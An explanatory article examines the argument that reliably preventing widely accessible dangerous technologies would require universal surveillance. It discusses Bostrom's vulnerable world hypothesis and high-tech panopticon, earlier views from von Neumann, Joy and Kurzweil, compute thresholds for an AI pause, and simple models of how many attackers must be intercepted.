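# Ubiquitous surveillance as the endpoint of preventing dangerous technology

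## The argument and the terms it uses

The surveillance argument about dangerous technology is that if almost anyone can reproduce a technology that does enormous harm, a government can reliably prevent the harm only by watching everyone. Some people take this as a reason to build up surveillance, and others as a reason to stop trying to prevent the technology.

Nuclear weapons show how prevention normally works. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to produce. A government that wants to keep its citizens from building one has to watch reactors, enrichment plants and the material that leaves them, and has little need to know what its citizens do all day. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined that physics had turned out differently, so that a person could set off a nuclear explosion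 with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass.

Controlling the ingredients would then be almost impossible. A state could ban glass production and confiscate window panes, but pieces of glass would lie around the landscape for a long time, and some people would hide their batteries before the police arrived. Keeping the method secret would also fail, because any inventive science student could rediscover it. The remaining option would be to police people directly. Bostrom pictures informant networks with big rewards, frequent police raids on private homes and continuous digital monitoring. He calls this the optimistic scenario and contrasts it with a pessimistic one in which law and order break down.

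Enriched uranium is a chokepoint, meaning a scarce input that can be controlled to limit a technology without watching everyone who might use it. Where there is no chokepoint, a state has to rely on preventive policing, which means detecting and stopping a forbidden act before anyone carries it out. Most criminal law instead punishes people afterwards. Punishment afterwards is tolerable for burglary, because society survives the burglary and most would-be burglars fear prison, but it does little to stop someone who is willing to die while destroying a city.

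### Five premises and a conclusion

Spelled out, the argument has five premises.

1. Many people can do it. This is false if some step still takes skill, teamwork or time that few people have.
2. Some of them will. This is false if the group of capable people is small enough, or screened well enough, to contain nobody with the motive.
3. Almost no failure is tolerable. This is false if society can absorb the damage from an occasional success.
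4. No scarce input can be controlled. This is false if there is a chokepoint.
5. No adequate defence exists. This is false if vaccines, shelters, software patches or the like can keep the damage from a successful attack small.

The conclusion is that only monitoring everyone suffices.

The argument needs all five premises. If one fails, something narrower than universal monitoring may be enough, and which measure that is depends on which premise failed. For example, a technology can lack a good material chokepoint and still be out of most people's reach, as biological weapons have been. Matt Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, cites a 2014 book by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, which argues that few groups have managed to build such weapons because the laboratory work is hard. Access to materials mattered less, whereas it was a primary obstacle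 to nuclear terrorism. Clancy expects AI to lower the skill barrier, though he says it is unclear how far anyone can get without hands-on knowledge that is never written down.

Governments can also create chokepoints. Bostrom himself suggests that they could limit DNA synthesis to a small number of closely monitored providers, instead of letting anybody buy a synthesis machine. He presents this as partial protection against a limited set of dangers, which is fair, because it would not prevent dangers that don't require synthetic DNA.

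How many attacks a society can afford to miss depends on how much damage a single successful attack does. Bostrom compares two cases in which five semi-skilled people work for a year, producing either a single bulky bomb of a few kilotons or a biological agent that kills billions from a single release. The effort is the same, and presumably so is the number of people who would attempt it. Most cities would probably survive in a world with the bomb, and a police force that stopped nine teams out of ten would be very valuable. The same police force would fail against the pathogen, because one remaining team could still kill billions.

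Without the word "reliably", the conclusion would be false, since governments prevent many crimes without watching everyone.

The five premises, if true, rule out the alternatives to universal monitoring, but they don't show that universal monitoring would work. Analysts might miss the signal, officials might be corrupt, and one uncooperative country might be enough to make it fail. A person could accept every premise and still conclude that nothing will reliably prevent the catastrophe.

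### Necessity and drift

People who say that prevention "leads to" mass surveillance may be making either of two claims. The necessity claim is that reliable prevention requires pervasive monitoring. The drift claim is that limited monitoring tends to grow into pervasive monitoring, whether or not prevention requires it.

If a rule required DNA synthesis companies to screen their orders, someone who makes the necessity claim would expect it to fail, because people would eventually synthesize what they want at home and the state would have to look inside the home. Someone who makes the drift claim might think the rule would work well, but worry that the police would ask for the order records in an unrelated investigation, that a later government would add more products to the screening list, and that nobody would ever repeal any of it.

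The necessity claim and the drift claim call for different evidence. The necessity claim is about what a technology requires and what a given control can catch, so the relevant evidence comes from calculation and engineering. The drift claim is about how institutions behave, so the relevant evidence comes from the history of agencies that began with narrow powers. Neither claim implies the other. An agency could expand even if the chokepoint it guards is adequate, and a legislature could hold an agency to its narrow powers while the agency failed to stop the technology.

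Monitoring that expands because the task has grown can be mistaken for drift. Suppose a technology gets cheaper every year, so that inspectors who once had to visit ten sites must now visit ten thousand. This expansion falls under the necessity claim, although the need arises later. A legal limit on the agency's powers would not answer that claim, because it would only stop the agency from doing its job.

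### One conclusion, two policies

The necessity claim is that a society must accept pervasive monitoring if it wants reliable prevention. Even if this is true, people can validly draw opposite conclusions from it about what to do. Someone who thinks the catastrophe would be worse than the monitoring can conclude in favour of the monitoring, while someone who thinks the monitoring would be intolerable can conclude against prevention. They disagree about which outcome is worse, and perhaps about how likely the catastrophe is.

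Bostrom cautiously adopts the first reading. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that at some level of technology, civilization is extremely likely to be devastated unless policing and global governance become far stronger. He thinks even people who deeply distrust government surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if it were necessary to prevent occasional region-wide destruction. But he regards the hypothesis as an open question and treats the case for surveillance as one consideration to weigh against others. Critics of an AI pause tend to adopt the second reading.

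The second reading has a weak point. The necessity claim rules out only *reliable* prevention without mass surveillance. Someone who finds the surveillance intolerable therefore has a reason to give up on reliable prevention. To give up on partial prevention too, they would need a further argument that stopping some attempts, or delaying them all by some years, isn't worthwhile.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

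Parts of the argument are much older than the current debate. The mathematician John von Neumann (1955) wrote *Can we survive technology?* for *Fortune* magazine while he was a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission. He thought that the effects of technology had begun to span the whole earth while political units stayed small, and he rejected what he called the "pseudosolution" of inhibiting one particularly obnoxious technology and keeping the rest.

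Von Neumann had several reasons to doubt that a dangerous technology could be banned. The branches of technology, and the sciences beneath them, are so intertwined that in the long run stopping any one of them would mean ending all technological progress. Useful and harmful techniques also lie so close together that nobody can keep them apart for long. He based this on experience with military secrecy, which he thought worked for perhaps half a decade. A ban would have to last much longer, and every state would have a competitive reason to cheat. So the ban would need worldwide enforcement, by an authority "of such scope and perfection" that its existence would mean the world had already solved its international problems. The reason he considered most important was that prohibiting invention went against the whole ethos of the industrial age, and he doubted that anything short of the feared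 disasters would change that.

Von Neumann does not mention surveillance in any of this. He was worried about states and war, and the enforcement problem he described was getting governments to obey. He did not conclude that the situation was hopeless. He would have liked war to be eliminated, and failing that he recommended a long sequence of small, correct decisions.

Von Neumann's claim about intertwining is strong, and he mostly asserted it. It is also a claim about the long run. He was looking for a permanent separation, so he counted half a decade as failure. Clancy makes the natural reply that a delay of several years could be quite valuable if some other technology, possibly advanced AI, might supply a defence in the meantime.

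Bill Joy (2000) introduced the threat from individuals into the argument in *Why the future doesn't need us*, a *Wired* article about genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) and robotics. Joy was chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems. Nuclear weapons had required rare raw materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical programmes had tended to need large-scale activity. He thought the new technologies would require only knowledge, without large facilities or rare materials, and that a small release could become a large one because the products could copy themselves.

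Joy also rejected defence, arguing that shields against these technologies would not be ready in time and that building them would be at least as dangerous as the technologies they were meant to stop. He pointed out that one proposed shield, a nanotechnological immune system for the whole biosphere, could attack the biosphere instead. The only realistic option he saw was relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the unilateral American decision to abandon biological weapons, which later treaties on biological and chemical weapons built on.

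By 2000 most of the premises were in place, and Joy saw what they implied. Enforcing relinquishment would require verification "on an unprecedented scale", online as well as at physical sites, and he expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy and freedom of action. But he had in mind inspections of laboratories and companies, not surveillance of people's homes. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct and have the courage to blow the whistle.

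If knowledge alone is enough to create the danger, inspecting laboratories can help only before the discovery becomes public. Until then, the people who might make it are a fairly small group with visible workplaces, whereas afterward anyone who can read the discovery could use it. Relinquishment therefore depends on acting early, and it gets weaker the closer the knowledge already is.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied a few months later in *Promise and Peril* (2000). He agreed with Joy about the dangers, and said he often ended up defending their feasibility against sceptics, but he disagreed about the remedy. He argued that nanotechnology, for instance, could not be cancelled like a single project, because a great many separate efforts to make devices smaller were leading to it. A broad ban would also deny treatments to sick people and push the work underground, where the least responsible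 practitioners, including terrorists, would have a monopoly on deadly expertise. He later wrote that only a worldwide totalitarian system could stop progress across all these fields, and that even this would probably fail, since underground work would favour destructive uses while responsible researchers lost the tools they needed to build defences.

This is an early example of the argument being used against prevention, and it goes further than the necessity claim, because Kurzweil came to doubt that even total control would be enough. He opposed broad relinquishment but supported what he called fine-grained relinquishment, such as a guideline that nanotechnologists not build things able to copy themselves in a natural environment. He also accepted regulatory oversight and computer-assisted surveillance by law enforcement. His main hope was defence, and his evidence for it was the computer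 virus, which by his estimate did damage worth less than a tenth of one percent of the benefit of computers and networks. This evidence is weak because, as he conceded, computer viruses rarely kill anyone. He found that encouraging, since people would respond far more intensely to a lethal threat, but a defence that learns from each attack works only if people survive to improve it.

### Terms for the case of AI

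When the dangerous technology is an AI model, what a government would have to watch depends on whether it wants to control training or running. During training, computers adjust the model's parameters, often many billions of numbers, by processing huge amounts of data. Running a model means using the finished parameters to answer a question or carry out a task. A large training run occupies a great many chips for weeks or months, while running the finished model once takes a tiny fraction of that computation.

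Training runs are usually measured by the total FLOP they use, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer. Computing facilities are usually measured in H100-equivalents, where one H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 FLOP per second at its peak on the kind of arithmetic that AI training uses. At that rate, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take one chip more than 300 years, or 10,000 chips about twelve days. Real runs fall well short of the peak, so 10,000 chips would need something more like weeks. An inspector trying to find a run of that size would be looking for a large building with a heavy electricity supply. This makes advanced chips a possible chokepoint, much like enriched uranium.

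An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on suitable hardware. Once the parameters are published, authorities can no longer control access to that model by restricting training, because that expensive step is already done, and they cannot recall the copies.

An AI pause is an enforced halt, brief or indefinite, to the development of AI beyond a set level. How much monitoring it needs depends heavily on that level and on what the pause forbids. A halt to training runs above 10^25 FLOP applies to the owners of large facilities, whereas a rule against running models that people have already downloaded would apply to anyone with a good enough computer.

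## Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis and the high-tech panopticon

Joy and Kurzweil argued about a few technologies they could already name. Bostrom was also worried about inventions nobody has thought of yet. He compares human creativity to pulling balls out of an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and others have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People have no way of putting a ball back, and he thinks they have avoided a black one so far by luck, since they have not been particularly careful about what they invent.

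The urn metaphor treats each invention as an independent draw whose colour is a complete surprise. Bostrom admits that this is too simple, since researchers often get some warning of where a line of work will lead, and one invention tends to bring others with it. In April 2019, some months before the paper came out, he discussed the idea at the TED conference with Chris Anderson, the head of TED (transcript on Amara). Anderson objected that the urn makes the future look settled. Bostrom answered that people would eventually pull out all the balls if they kept inventing, but that some might be golden balls that protect against the black ones, and he did not know which would come first.

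### Easy nukes

Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment is about a bomb made from a battery, some metal and glass. In it, the government ends up using police raids and informants after trying nearly everything else.

He begins in 1933 with Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In the imagined history, Szilard sees that he has to keep the discovery secret. If he doesn't tell his colleagues why they should stop publishing, few of them will listen, and if he does tell them, more people know. (The real Szilard did ask physicists to hold back work on fission, with some partial successes.)

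Suppose he then persuades President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories. The government can't explain the ban without giving away the secret. Physics departments close, and their students and professors try to guess what the danger is. Some of them guess right. One reveals it to impress a colleague, another publishes it because he thinks the ban is wrong, and meanwhile scientists abroad make the discovery on their own. The chance that everyone keeps a secret shrinks towards zero as the number of people who know it grows. If 1,000 people know it and each independently has a one-in-200 chance of publishing, the chance that none of them publishes is less than one in a hundred.

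Next, probably after a few cities have already been destroyed, the state turns to confiscation. Metal is too basic to civilization to remove, so the state confiscates glass, batteries and magnets, and punishes possession harshly, perhaps with execution on the spot. But these are ordinary household objects, so banning them gives the state a reason to search homes.

Anderson objected that if nuclear explosions were that easy, the Earth would never have been stable enough for life to evolve. Bostrom replied that some things are easy to do on purpose but don't happen by chance, such as stacking ten blocks. That seems right, and in any case his point is that nobody could have known how hard a bomb would be to make before physicists did the work. The story shows that the five premises of the surveillance argument could all hold at once. But because Bostrom stipulates them, it gives no evidence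 about how often a real technology would meet all five.

### The hypothesis

Bostrom's formal statement is a conditional. If technological development continues, people will at some point have a set of capabilities that makes the devastation of civilization "extremely likely", unless civilization "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". The semi-anarchic default condition is his name for the present order, and it has three features:

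- Limited capacity for preventive policing. States can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even where more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes the act.
- Limited capacity for global governance. No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, particularly where states have vital security interests at stake.
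- Diverse motivations. Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few people would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

Bostrom also defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 percent that lasts for over a decade. Both are far outside modern experience. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of humanity, and world GDP fell by an estimated 15 percent or less in the Great Depression. He set the threshold well below extinction because he thought the danger of such losses would be enough to outweigh reasonable objections to leaving the present order.

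Even if the hypothesis is true, civilization could survive by leaving the default condition in time. Bostrom distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability, and whether leaving that condition would involve surveillance depends on the kind.

### Four types of vulnerability

A Type-1 vulnerability is a technology so destructive and so easy to use that, in the default condition, the apocalyptic residual would make devastation extremely likely. The standard example is "easy nukes". In that scenario, hundreds of people might each destroy one city without needing to know of each other. One person would be unlikely to destroy civilization alone, because carrying hundreds of bombs to hundreds of cities without getting caught would be very hard.

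In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors (usually states) can cause devastation and have incentives to do so. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". During the Cold War, each superpower kept nuclear missiles on submarines that the other seemed unable to eliminate, so neither could attack without expecting retaliation. If someone had invented an easy way to track the submarines, whichever side struck first might have come through relatively unharmed, and each would have had to fear that the other was about to strike.

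A Type-2b vulnerability arises when a great many actors each have an incentive to do something slightly damaging, and the damage adds up to devastation. Bostrom imagines a "worse global warming", in which the climate is so sensitive to greenhouse gases that temperatures rise by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about three.

Finally, a Type-0 vulnerability is a technology with a hidden risk that, by default, leads to a devastating accident when the technology is discovered. In Bostrom's "surprising strangelets" scenario, a high-energy physics experiment sets off a process that turns ordinary matter into an exotic form called strange matter and destroys the planet. Better coordination would not have helped, because everyone involved would still have wrongly believed that the benefits outweighed the risks.

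Surveillance of individuals is central only to Type-1. In the safe first strike, governments make the dangerous decision, and watching its citizens does not make a government less afraid of its rival. Bostrom thinks stronger domestic control might even make wars worse, because the bloodiest ones have depended on states that were good at taxation, conscription and propaganda. In the global warming case, emissions build up slowly, so a state can hold polluters to account afterwards and does not need to catch all of them. Bostrom allows that some Type-2b cases might need much more surveillance, for example if an invention made criminal enterprises far easier to scale up. Monitoring would not help in the strangelet case, because the physicists would be doing approved work.

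A person could therefore accept the vulnerable world hypothesis because of weapons that make a first strike safe, and still reject the necessity claim. That claim follows only if some black balls are Type-1 and nothing less intrusive than pervasive monitoring can stop them.

### Ruling out the alternatives

Bostrom arrives at preventive policing by elimination, arguing that none of the other ways to make a vulnerable world safe is a general solution.

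One option Bostrom considers is to stop developing technology, which would require people almost everywhere to stop inventing. He thinks this is unrealistic, and that permanent stagnation would itself count as an existential catastrophe. He does favour holding back particular lines of research. For example, using lasers to enrich uranium would make bombs easier to build, and slightly cheaper nuclear power hardly seems worth that. More broadly, he recommends what he calls differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Delaying a dangerous technology by even a month could matter if it would pose a significant risk every month until a defence is ready. But delay is not enough if attack stays much easier than defence.

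Another approach is to change what people want, so that nobody would use the technology to destroy. Bostrom thinks this would do little against Type-1 vulnerabilities. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many willing people it would take. A future technology might let one person kill a million people, or everyone alive, and he suggests treating each of the roughly four orders of magnitude in between as about equally likely. Halving the number of willing people is a change of only 0.3 orders of magnitude (the base-10 logarithm of 2), so it would avert catastrophe in about 0.3/4, or 7.5 percent, of cases.

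Changing motives looks more promising where few people have the power to do harm. If a technology at first required expertise and equipment found only in a certain type of laboratory, vetting the staff could meaningfully reduce the risk for the first few years. Similarly, the possibility of a safe first strike would be much less alarming if the two states were as friendly as Finland and Sweden.

Censorship of dangerous research has a poor record. A dispute over whether journals should publish certain avian flu results drew more attention to them, and most attempts by scientists to censor themselves have been half-hearted. Bostrom notes that this record may mislead, since successful suppression might never become public. His stronger objection to censorship is that others can rediscover what was suppressed, as in his "easy nukes" thought experiment.

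Bostrom covers the remaining measures briefly. Controls on materials fail in a case like easy nukes, and deterrence fails against the apocalyptic residual. One laboratory's caution does little good if careless laboratories come after it, and risk assessment helps only if it leads someone to take another precaution.

Bostrom is left with extremely effective preventive policing inside states and strong global governance between them. Some dangers would require both. If one release of a pathogen could kill billions, a single country that refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protected their privacy, would leave everyone else exposed. He compares such a country to a failed state that gives pirates and terrorists a safe haven. He thinks a world with both capacities could withstand most vulnerabilities and safely go on inventing.

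### A general solution

Bostrom's argument depends heavily on the word "general", because he is looking for a way to deal with the whole range of possible black balls, including ones that nobody foresees. He sets aside controlling materials because it would fail against easy nukes, and vetting staff because it would fail once amateurs could do the work. But a measure that fails against some imaginable technology may work well against the technology people actually face, and there may be no real technology that would defeat every targeted measure. He also considers the measures mostly one at a time, though several imperfect ones might be adequate together.

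Bostrom suggests starting with targeted measures, including background checks for laboratory staff, stricter rules about who can buy biotechnology supplies, better tracking of equipment, protection for whistleblowers and work on air filtration. In the TED conversation he suggested that there could be as few as four or five DNA synthesis providers in the world. But he cautions that such measures protect against only some scenarios and might not last.

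That is a serious reservation for anyone preparing for unknown inventions. Someone deciding what to do about a known technology has to repeat the elimination using that technology's actual properties, and may get a different answer.

Bostrom also doesn't list defence among the options he eliminates. Instead, he accounts for it by saying that a vulnerability ends once people can affordably stop the technology from causing unacceptable damage. His argument therefore applies to the period before an adequate defence exists. He leaves open how long that period would last, and for some technologies it could last forever.

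### The high-tech panopticon

Bostrom sketches a "high-tech panopticon" to show what very intensive surveillance could look like. The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch any inmate.

In Bostrom's high-tech panopticon, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio, and AI software works out what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other cues. If the software detects something suspicious, it relays the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", a vast office complex that operates around the clock, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can ask the wearer through the tag for an explanation or a better view, and can send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Police may arrest someone who carries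 on after repeated warnings. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can see them, which includes most indoor spaces and vehicles.

As safeguards, the system's software blurs intimate body parts and can withhold faces and names until they are needed for an investigation. Both software and human overseers monitor the officers. Bostrom also suggests a variation in which 100 randomly chosen citizens watch an anonymized feed, which goes to the authorities if at least ten of the citizens think it needs investigating. A more limited version would require tags only for people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern".

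How well this would work depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether they look different from things people should be free to do. The tag would be good at getting around encryption, because the authorities would not have to break it if a camera could see the screen. It would be worse at telling apart two people whose work looks the same, such as a biologist growing a virus for a vaccine and one growing it for an attack. Bostrom finds it plausible that a state using existing technology to the fullest could handle "a considerable chunk" of Type-1 vulnerabilities, but he doesn't test this on particular cases.

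Bostrom describes two ways the panopticon could become politically possible. In one, monitoring might grow gradually because it is convenient, through consumer apps, targeted advertising and efforts to stop crimes such as child abuse, until the full system is only a small step away. This resembles the drift claim, except that the process need not start with an attempt to prevent a catastrophe.

The other way is a shock. Bostrom expects that if terrorists had destroyed a few great cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. A state would do roughly that if it detained everyone who seemed to have a 1 percent chance of planning such an attack. Without such an obvious disaster, the will to act might never appear.

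### The 140-dollar figure

Bostrom writes that if the panopticon cost about 140 dollars per person per year, continuously monitoring the entire world population would cost less than 1 percent of world GDP. For the roughly 7.7 billion people alive when he published the paper, that would be almost 1.1 trillion dollars a year. He doesn't break down the 140 dollars or claim that the price has already fallen that far.

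His claim is true only if world GDP per head is above 14,000 dollars, since 140 dollars is 1 percent of that. In 2019 it was roughly 11,000 dollars at market exchange rates, so the panopticon would have cost about 1.3 percent of GDP. At purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, GDP per head was roughly 17,000 dollars and the share about 0.8 percent. Market rates are the better guide to the cost of cameras and computer chips, which countries buy at world prices. Purchasing power parity is more relevant to the officers' wages.

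The difference between 0.8 and 1.3 percent matters much less than whether 140 dollars a year, or about 38 cents a day, could ever pay for the device, the data connection, the storage, the analysis of every hour of video and a share of the officers' time. Bostrom relies on falling prices to make this possible. He also thinks that at such a price the system, if it works as advertised, would plausibly save money overall by nearly eliminating many crimes and cutting the cost of courts and prisons.

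### Why not wait?

Bostrom thinks there might not be time to build the panopticon once a black ball comes into view. This is his reply to anyone who accepts the argument so far but would prefer to wait until then.

On global governance, Bostrom points to the Cold War. Both superpowers faced an obvious risk of annihilation, and getting rid of most nuclear weapons would have greatly reduced it, but decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. Countries need time to agree that a measure is necessary, negotiate it and set it up, and one government may change its mind while another is still being persuaded. He acknowledges a more encouraging case in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

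Policing capacity is growing faster than global governance, but a reliable panopticon would still take many years to build. Bostrom imagines that a leading biology laboratory publishes a paper and that a week later a blogger explains how anybody could use the result for mass destruction. The state might then have hours or days to respond, so it would need a surveillance system that already existed. Bostrom suggests that states could develop the capability in advance and leave most of it unused. He admits that this would risk "turnkey totalitarianism", though he thinks safeguards might reduce the danger.

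The timing argument is persuasive for a technology that people can use at home within a week of its publication. But Bostrom also describes a slower case, in which only specialists can use a new technique for several years, giving governments time to introduce other countermeasures. Waiting is much less reckless in that case. How much to build in advance depends on how quickly dangerous techniques spread, which he doesn't estimate.

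A standby system would also be more intrusive than it sounds. If the warning might come only hours ahead, billions of people would already need to have tags, or at least live among the sensors. Even then, before anyone used the new method, officials would have to understand it and get the software to recognize it.

### What Bostrom endorses

Bostrom concludes that there is a "pro tanto reason" to strengthen surveillance and preventive policing, meaning a reason that other reasons may outweigh. In his view, the likelier the vulnerable world hypothesis is, the stronger this reason becomes, more or less in proportion. For the surveillance of individuals, the probability of a Type-1 vulnerability would be a better guide. He gives no verdict on the overall balance, and says he has left out most of the downsides because people already know them well. His reason also supports only the power to reliably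 suppress acts that a very large majority strongly opposes, so it would not support a state's monitoring of its political opponents.

Readers have disagreed about whether this amounts to advocacy. The Next Web (2019), a technology news site, called Bostrom's options for stabilizing the world "terrifying" but said he was not endorsing the view as correct. After the TED talk on 17 April 2019, Oxford's student newspaper, Cherwell, was less careful, reporting in *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor* that he had argued in favour of mass surveillance and suggested introducing freedom tags. Bostrom told Cherwell that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". He said the paper observes that a general capacity to protect civilization from black balls would require such surveillance.

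The transcript on Amara mostly supports him. He brought up the tag to illustrate what ubiquitous surveillance would mean, and joked that calling it a freedom tag would make it "go down better". Later he stressed that mass surveillance and global governance both have "huge downsides" and "massive risks".

The critics have some evidence too. Bostrom published the paper in a policy journal, and it opens with a list of policy implications, including that a general capacity to deal with Type-1 inventions would need real-time worldwide surveillance. In the popular essay *How vulnerable is the world?*, Bostrom and van der Merwe say that they offer no judgment about the balance of the arguments, but they end by telling anyone with influence over policing or global governance to consider that fundamental changes "might be the only way" to stabilize civilization. Some critics think that caveats count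 for little in writing addressed to policymakers, who may remember the proposal without its conditions.

*On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, a critical forum post, interprets Bostrom as claiming that we should consider ubiquitous surveillance to the extent that the hypothesis is true. This is about right. He wants surveillance to get more weight than it had received, but doesn't say whether we should favour it on balance. It is reasonable to complain that he gives its harms only about a paragraph, since anyone weighing them against the benefits has to look elsewhere for half of the material.

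Bostrom's later remarks focus more on the dangers of surveillance. In a November 2023 interview (UnHerd, 2023), he did not mention the paper by name, but said that a global totalitarian surveillance regime that could never be overthrown might, if it were bad enough, count as an existential catastrophe. Governments had been able to collect people's messages for decades, but needed a human analyst to read any one person's. He thought AI could analyse everybody's political opinions at once, and that a powerful regime might use this to make itself immune to overthrow. The 2019 paper left open how to weigh the risks of surveillance against the risks of going without it, and on his account either could lead to existential catastrophe.

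In the Clearer Thinking podcast interview *The path to utopia (with Nick Bostrom)* (25 August 2024), Bostrom said some people had accused him of advocating the freedom tag, although he had deliberately chosen the name to emphasize its Orwellian character. When the host asked for a good version of a world where everyone is monitored, he described a small village or kibbutz where people know a lot about each other, and imagined it scaled up, with no crime and no way for a fraudster to move on to new victims. He said his gut feeling was "more on the side of the punks" who defy the state, but that on reflection he probably didn't know what would make the future go best, and was closer to agnostic.

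## How many people would cause a catastrophe, and how many must be stopped

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual and would attack whatever the punishment. How much harm these people could do depends on how many of them are able to use the technology and how many the police stop. Over a given period, such as a year:

expected successes = people able × share willing × (1 − share intercepted)

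If all 8 billion people alive are able to cause a catastrophe and one in a million is willing, there are 8,000 would-be attackers. The police have to intercept 99.9875 percent of them to get the expected number of successes down to one. That is still not very safe, because if each attacker succeeds or fails independently, an average of one success means a 63 percent chance of at least one. Getting the average down to 0.01, for a chance of about 1 percent, takes 99.999875 percent interception, which means missing only one attacker in 800,000.

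Now suppose that only 10,000 people are able to cause a catastrophe, perhaps because the work takes years of training. If the same fraction of them are willing, the expected number of attackers is 0.01 before any policing. Keeping the technology out of most people's reach reduces the expected number of attackers as much as almost perfect policing of the whole world would.

The number of people able to cause a catastrophe matters more than the number watched because it can vary far more from one technology to another. Halving the number able has the same effect on the formula as halving the share who slip through. But extending surveillance from half the population to 99 percent cuts the expected number of successes by a factor of 50 at most, while reducing the number able from 8 billion to 10,000 cuts it by a factor of 800,000.

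The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that people able to cause a catastrophe are as likely as everyone else to be willing to do so. Vetting could lower the rate, while people who want to destroy the world could raise it by training for it.

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used a similar model to estimate how long a civilization would last if a single attack could end it. If E people are able to carry out such an attack and each has a probability P of doing so in any year, the median survival time is about 0.7/(E × P) years. As a rough guide to E, he counted the names on scientific articles about genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015 and found about 1.56 million, of which almost 180,000 appeared on five or more articles. He says that the number of people engineering organisms is certainly far smaller, so this is a count of people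 who might become able to carry out an attack after some future discovery.

*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) estimates a median survival time of 3.8 years if 180,000 people are able to carry out a catastrophic attack and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of doing so. If an attack also takes a lot of money, so that only 2,755 people or organizations could carry one out, the median rises to 251 years. But if one of those 2,755 has a 15 percent chance per year of attacking, it falls to 4.2 years. Average willingness to attack is therefore a poor guide to the risk when one person with the ability may already have decided to do it.

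### How many failures are tolerable

The 99.9875 percent figure assumes that a society can bear at most one successful attack. Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilization is the death of 15 percent of the world's population, which is 1.2 billion of 8 billion people. The number of attacks needed to reach it depends on how many people each one kills. The numbers below are for 8,000 would-be attackers, assuming that no two attacks kill the same people.

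| Deaths per successful attack | Successes that reach the threshold | Interception needed to stay below it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,200 | more than 85 percent |
| 10 million | 120 | more than 98.5 percent |
| 100 million | 12 | more than 99.85 percent |
| 1 billion | about 1 | about 99.99 percent |

The premise that almost no failure is tolerable is true of a pathogen that kills a billion people, but if a weapon kills a million, police could fail hundreds of times before civilization was devastated in Bostrom's sense.

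No government would call hundreds of millions of deaths tolerable, and most would make great sacrifices to prevent even one attack that killed a million people. But they might not accept every measure that could prevent one. Road accidents kill more than a million people a year worldwide, and societies put up with this because they value being able to drive. Someone could likewise think a small risk of losing a city is terrible and still prefer it to permanent surveillance of everyone, though that position is much harder to hold about a risk of losing most of humanity.

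### Where the 5 to 10 percent comes from

Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 percent. This estimate depends on his assumption that the number of attackers needed to cause a catastrophe is equally likely to fall in each of several orders of magnitude. If there are D orders of magnitude, the reduction is 0.30/D, or 10 percent for three orders of magnitude and 5 percent for six.

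The same reasoning applies to policing, because stopping half the attackers has the same effect as halving the number of people willing to attack. If the uncertainty spans four orders of magnitude, a police force that stops 90 percent of attackers removes only a quarter of the risk, and one that stops 99 percent removes half. Bostrom uses the calculation to argue that changing people's motives would do little, but it also implies that mediocre surveillance would do little.

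Unless we assume that the number of attackers needed is spread evenly over several orders of magnitude, halving the number of willing people could have almost any effect. If one attacker is enough and 8,000 are willing, reducing them to 4,000 prevents practically nothing. If 5,000 are needed, the same reduction prevents the catastrophe. If only 10,000 people are able, so that the expected number of attackers is 0.01, halving the share who are willing halves the risk. In Sotos's model, halving either E or P always doubles the median survival time. This helps little if the median rises from four years to eight, but a lot if it rises from 250 to 500.

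### Who would do it

Bostrom expects that some people would cause a catastrophe if they could, for reasons such as hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity, but he has no data to support his figure of "one in a million". He compares these people to malicious hackers, some of whom have shut down a city's services for ransom, but concedes that far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon.

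Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) also argue from population size in *Existential Terrorism*. They think it almost certain that, among roughly 8 billion people, "at least a handful" will decide to exterminate humanity. This is a much weaker claim than Bostrom's. If a handful means eight people, that is one person in a billion, and even if all eight were capable of it, stopping 87.5 percent of them would keep the expected number of successes at one.

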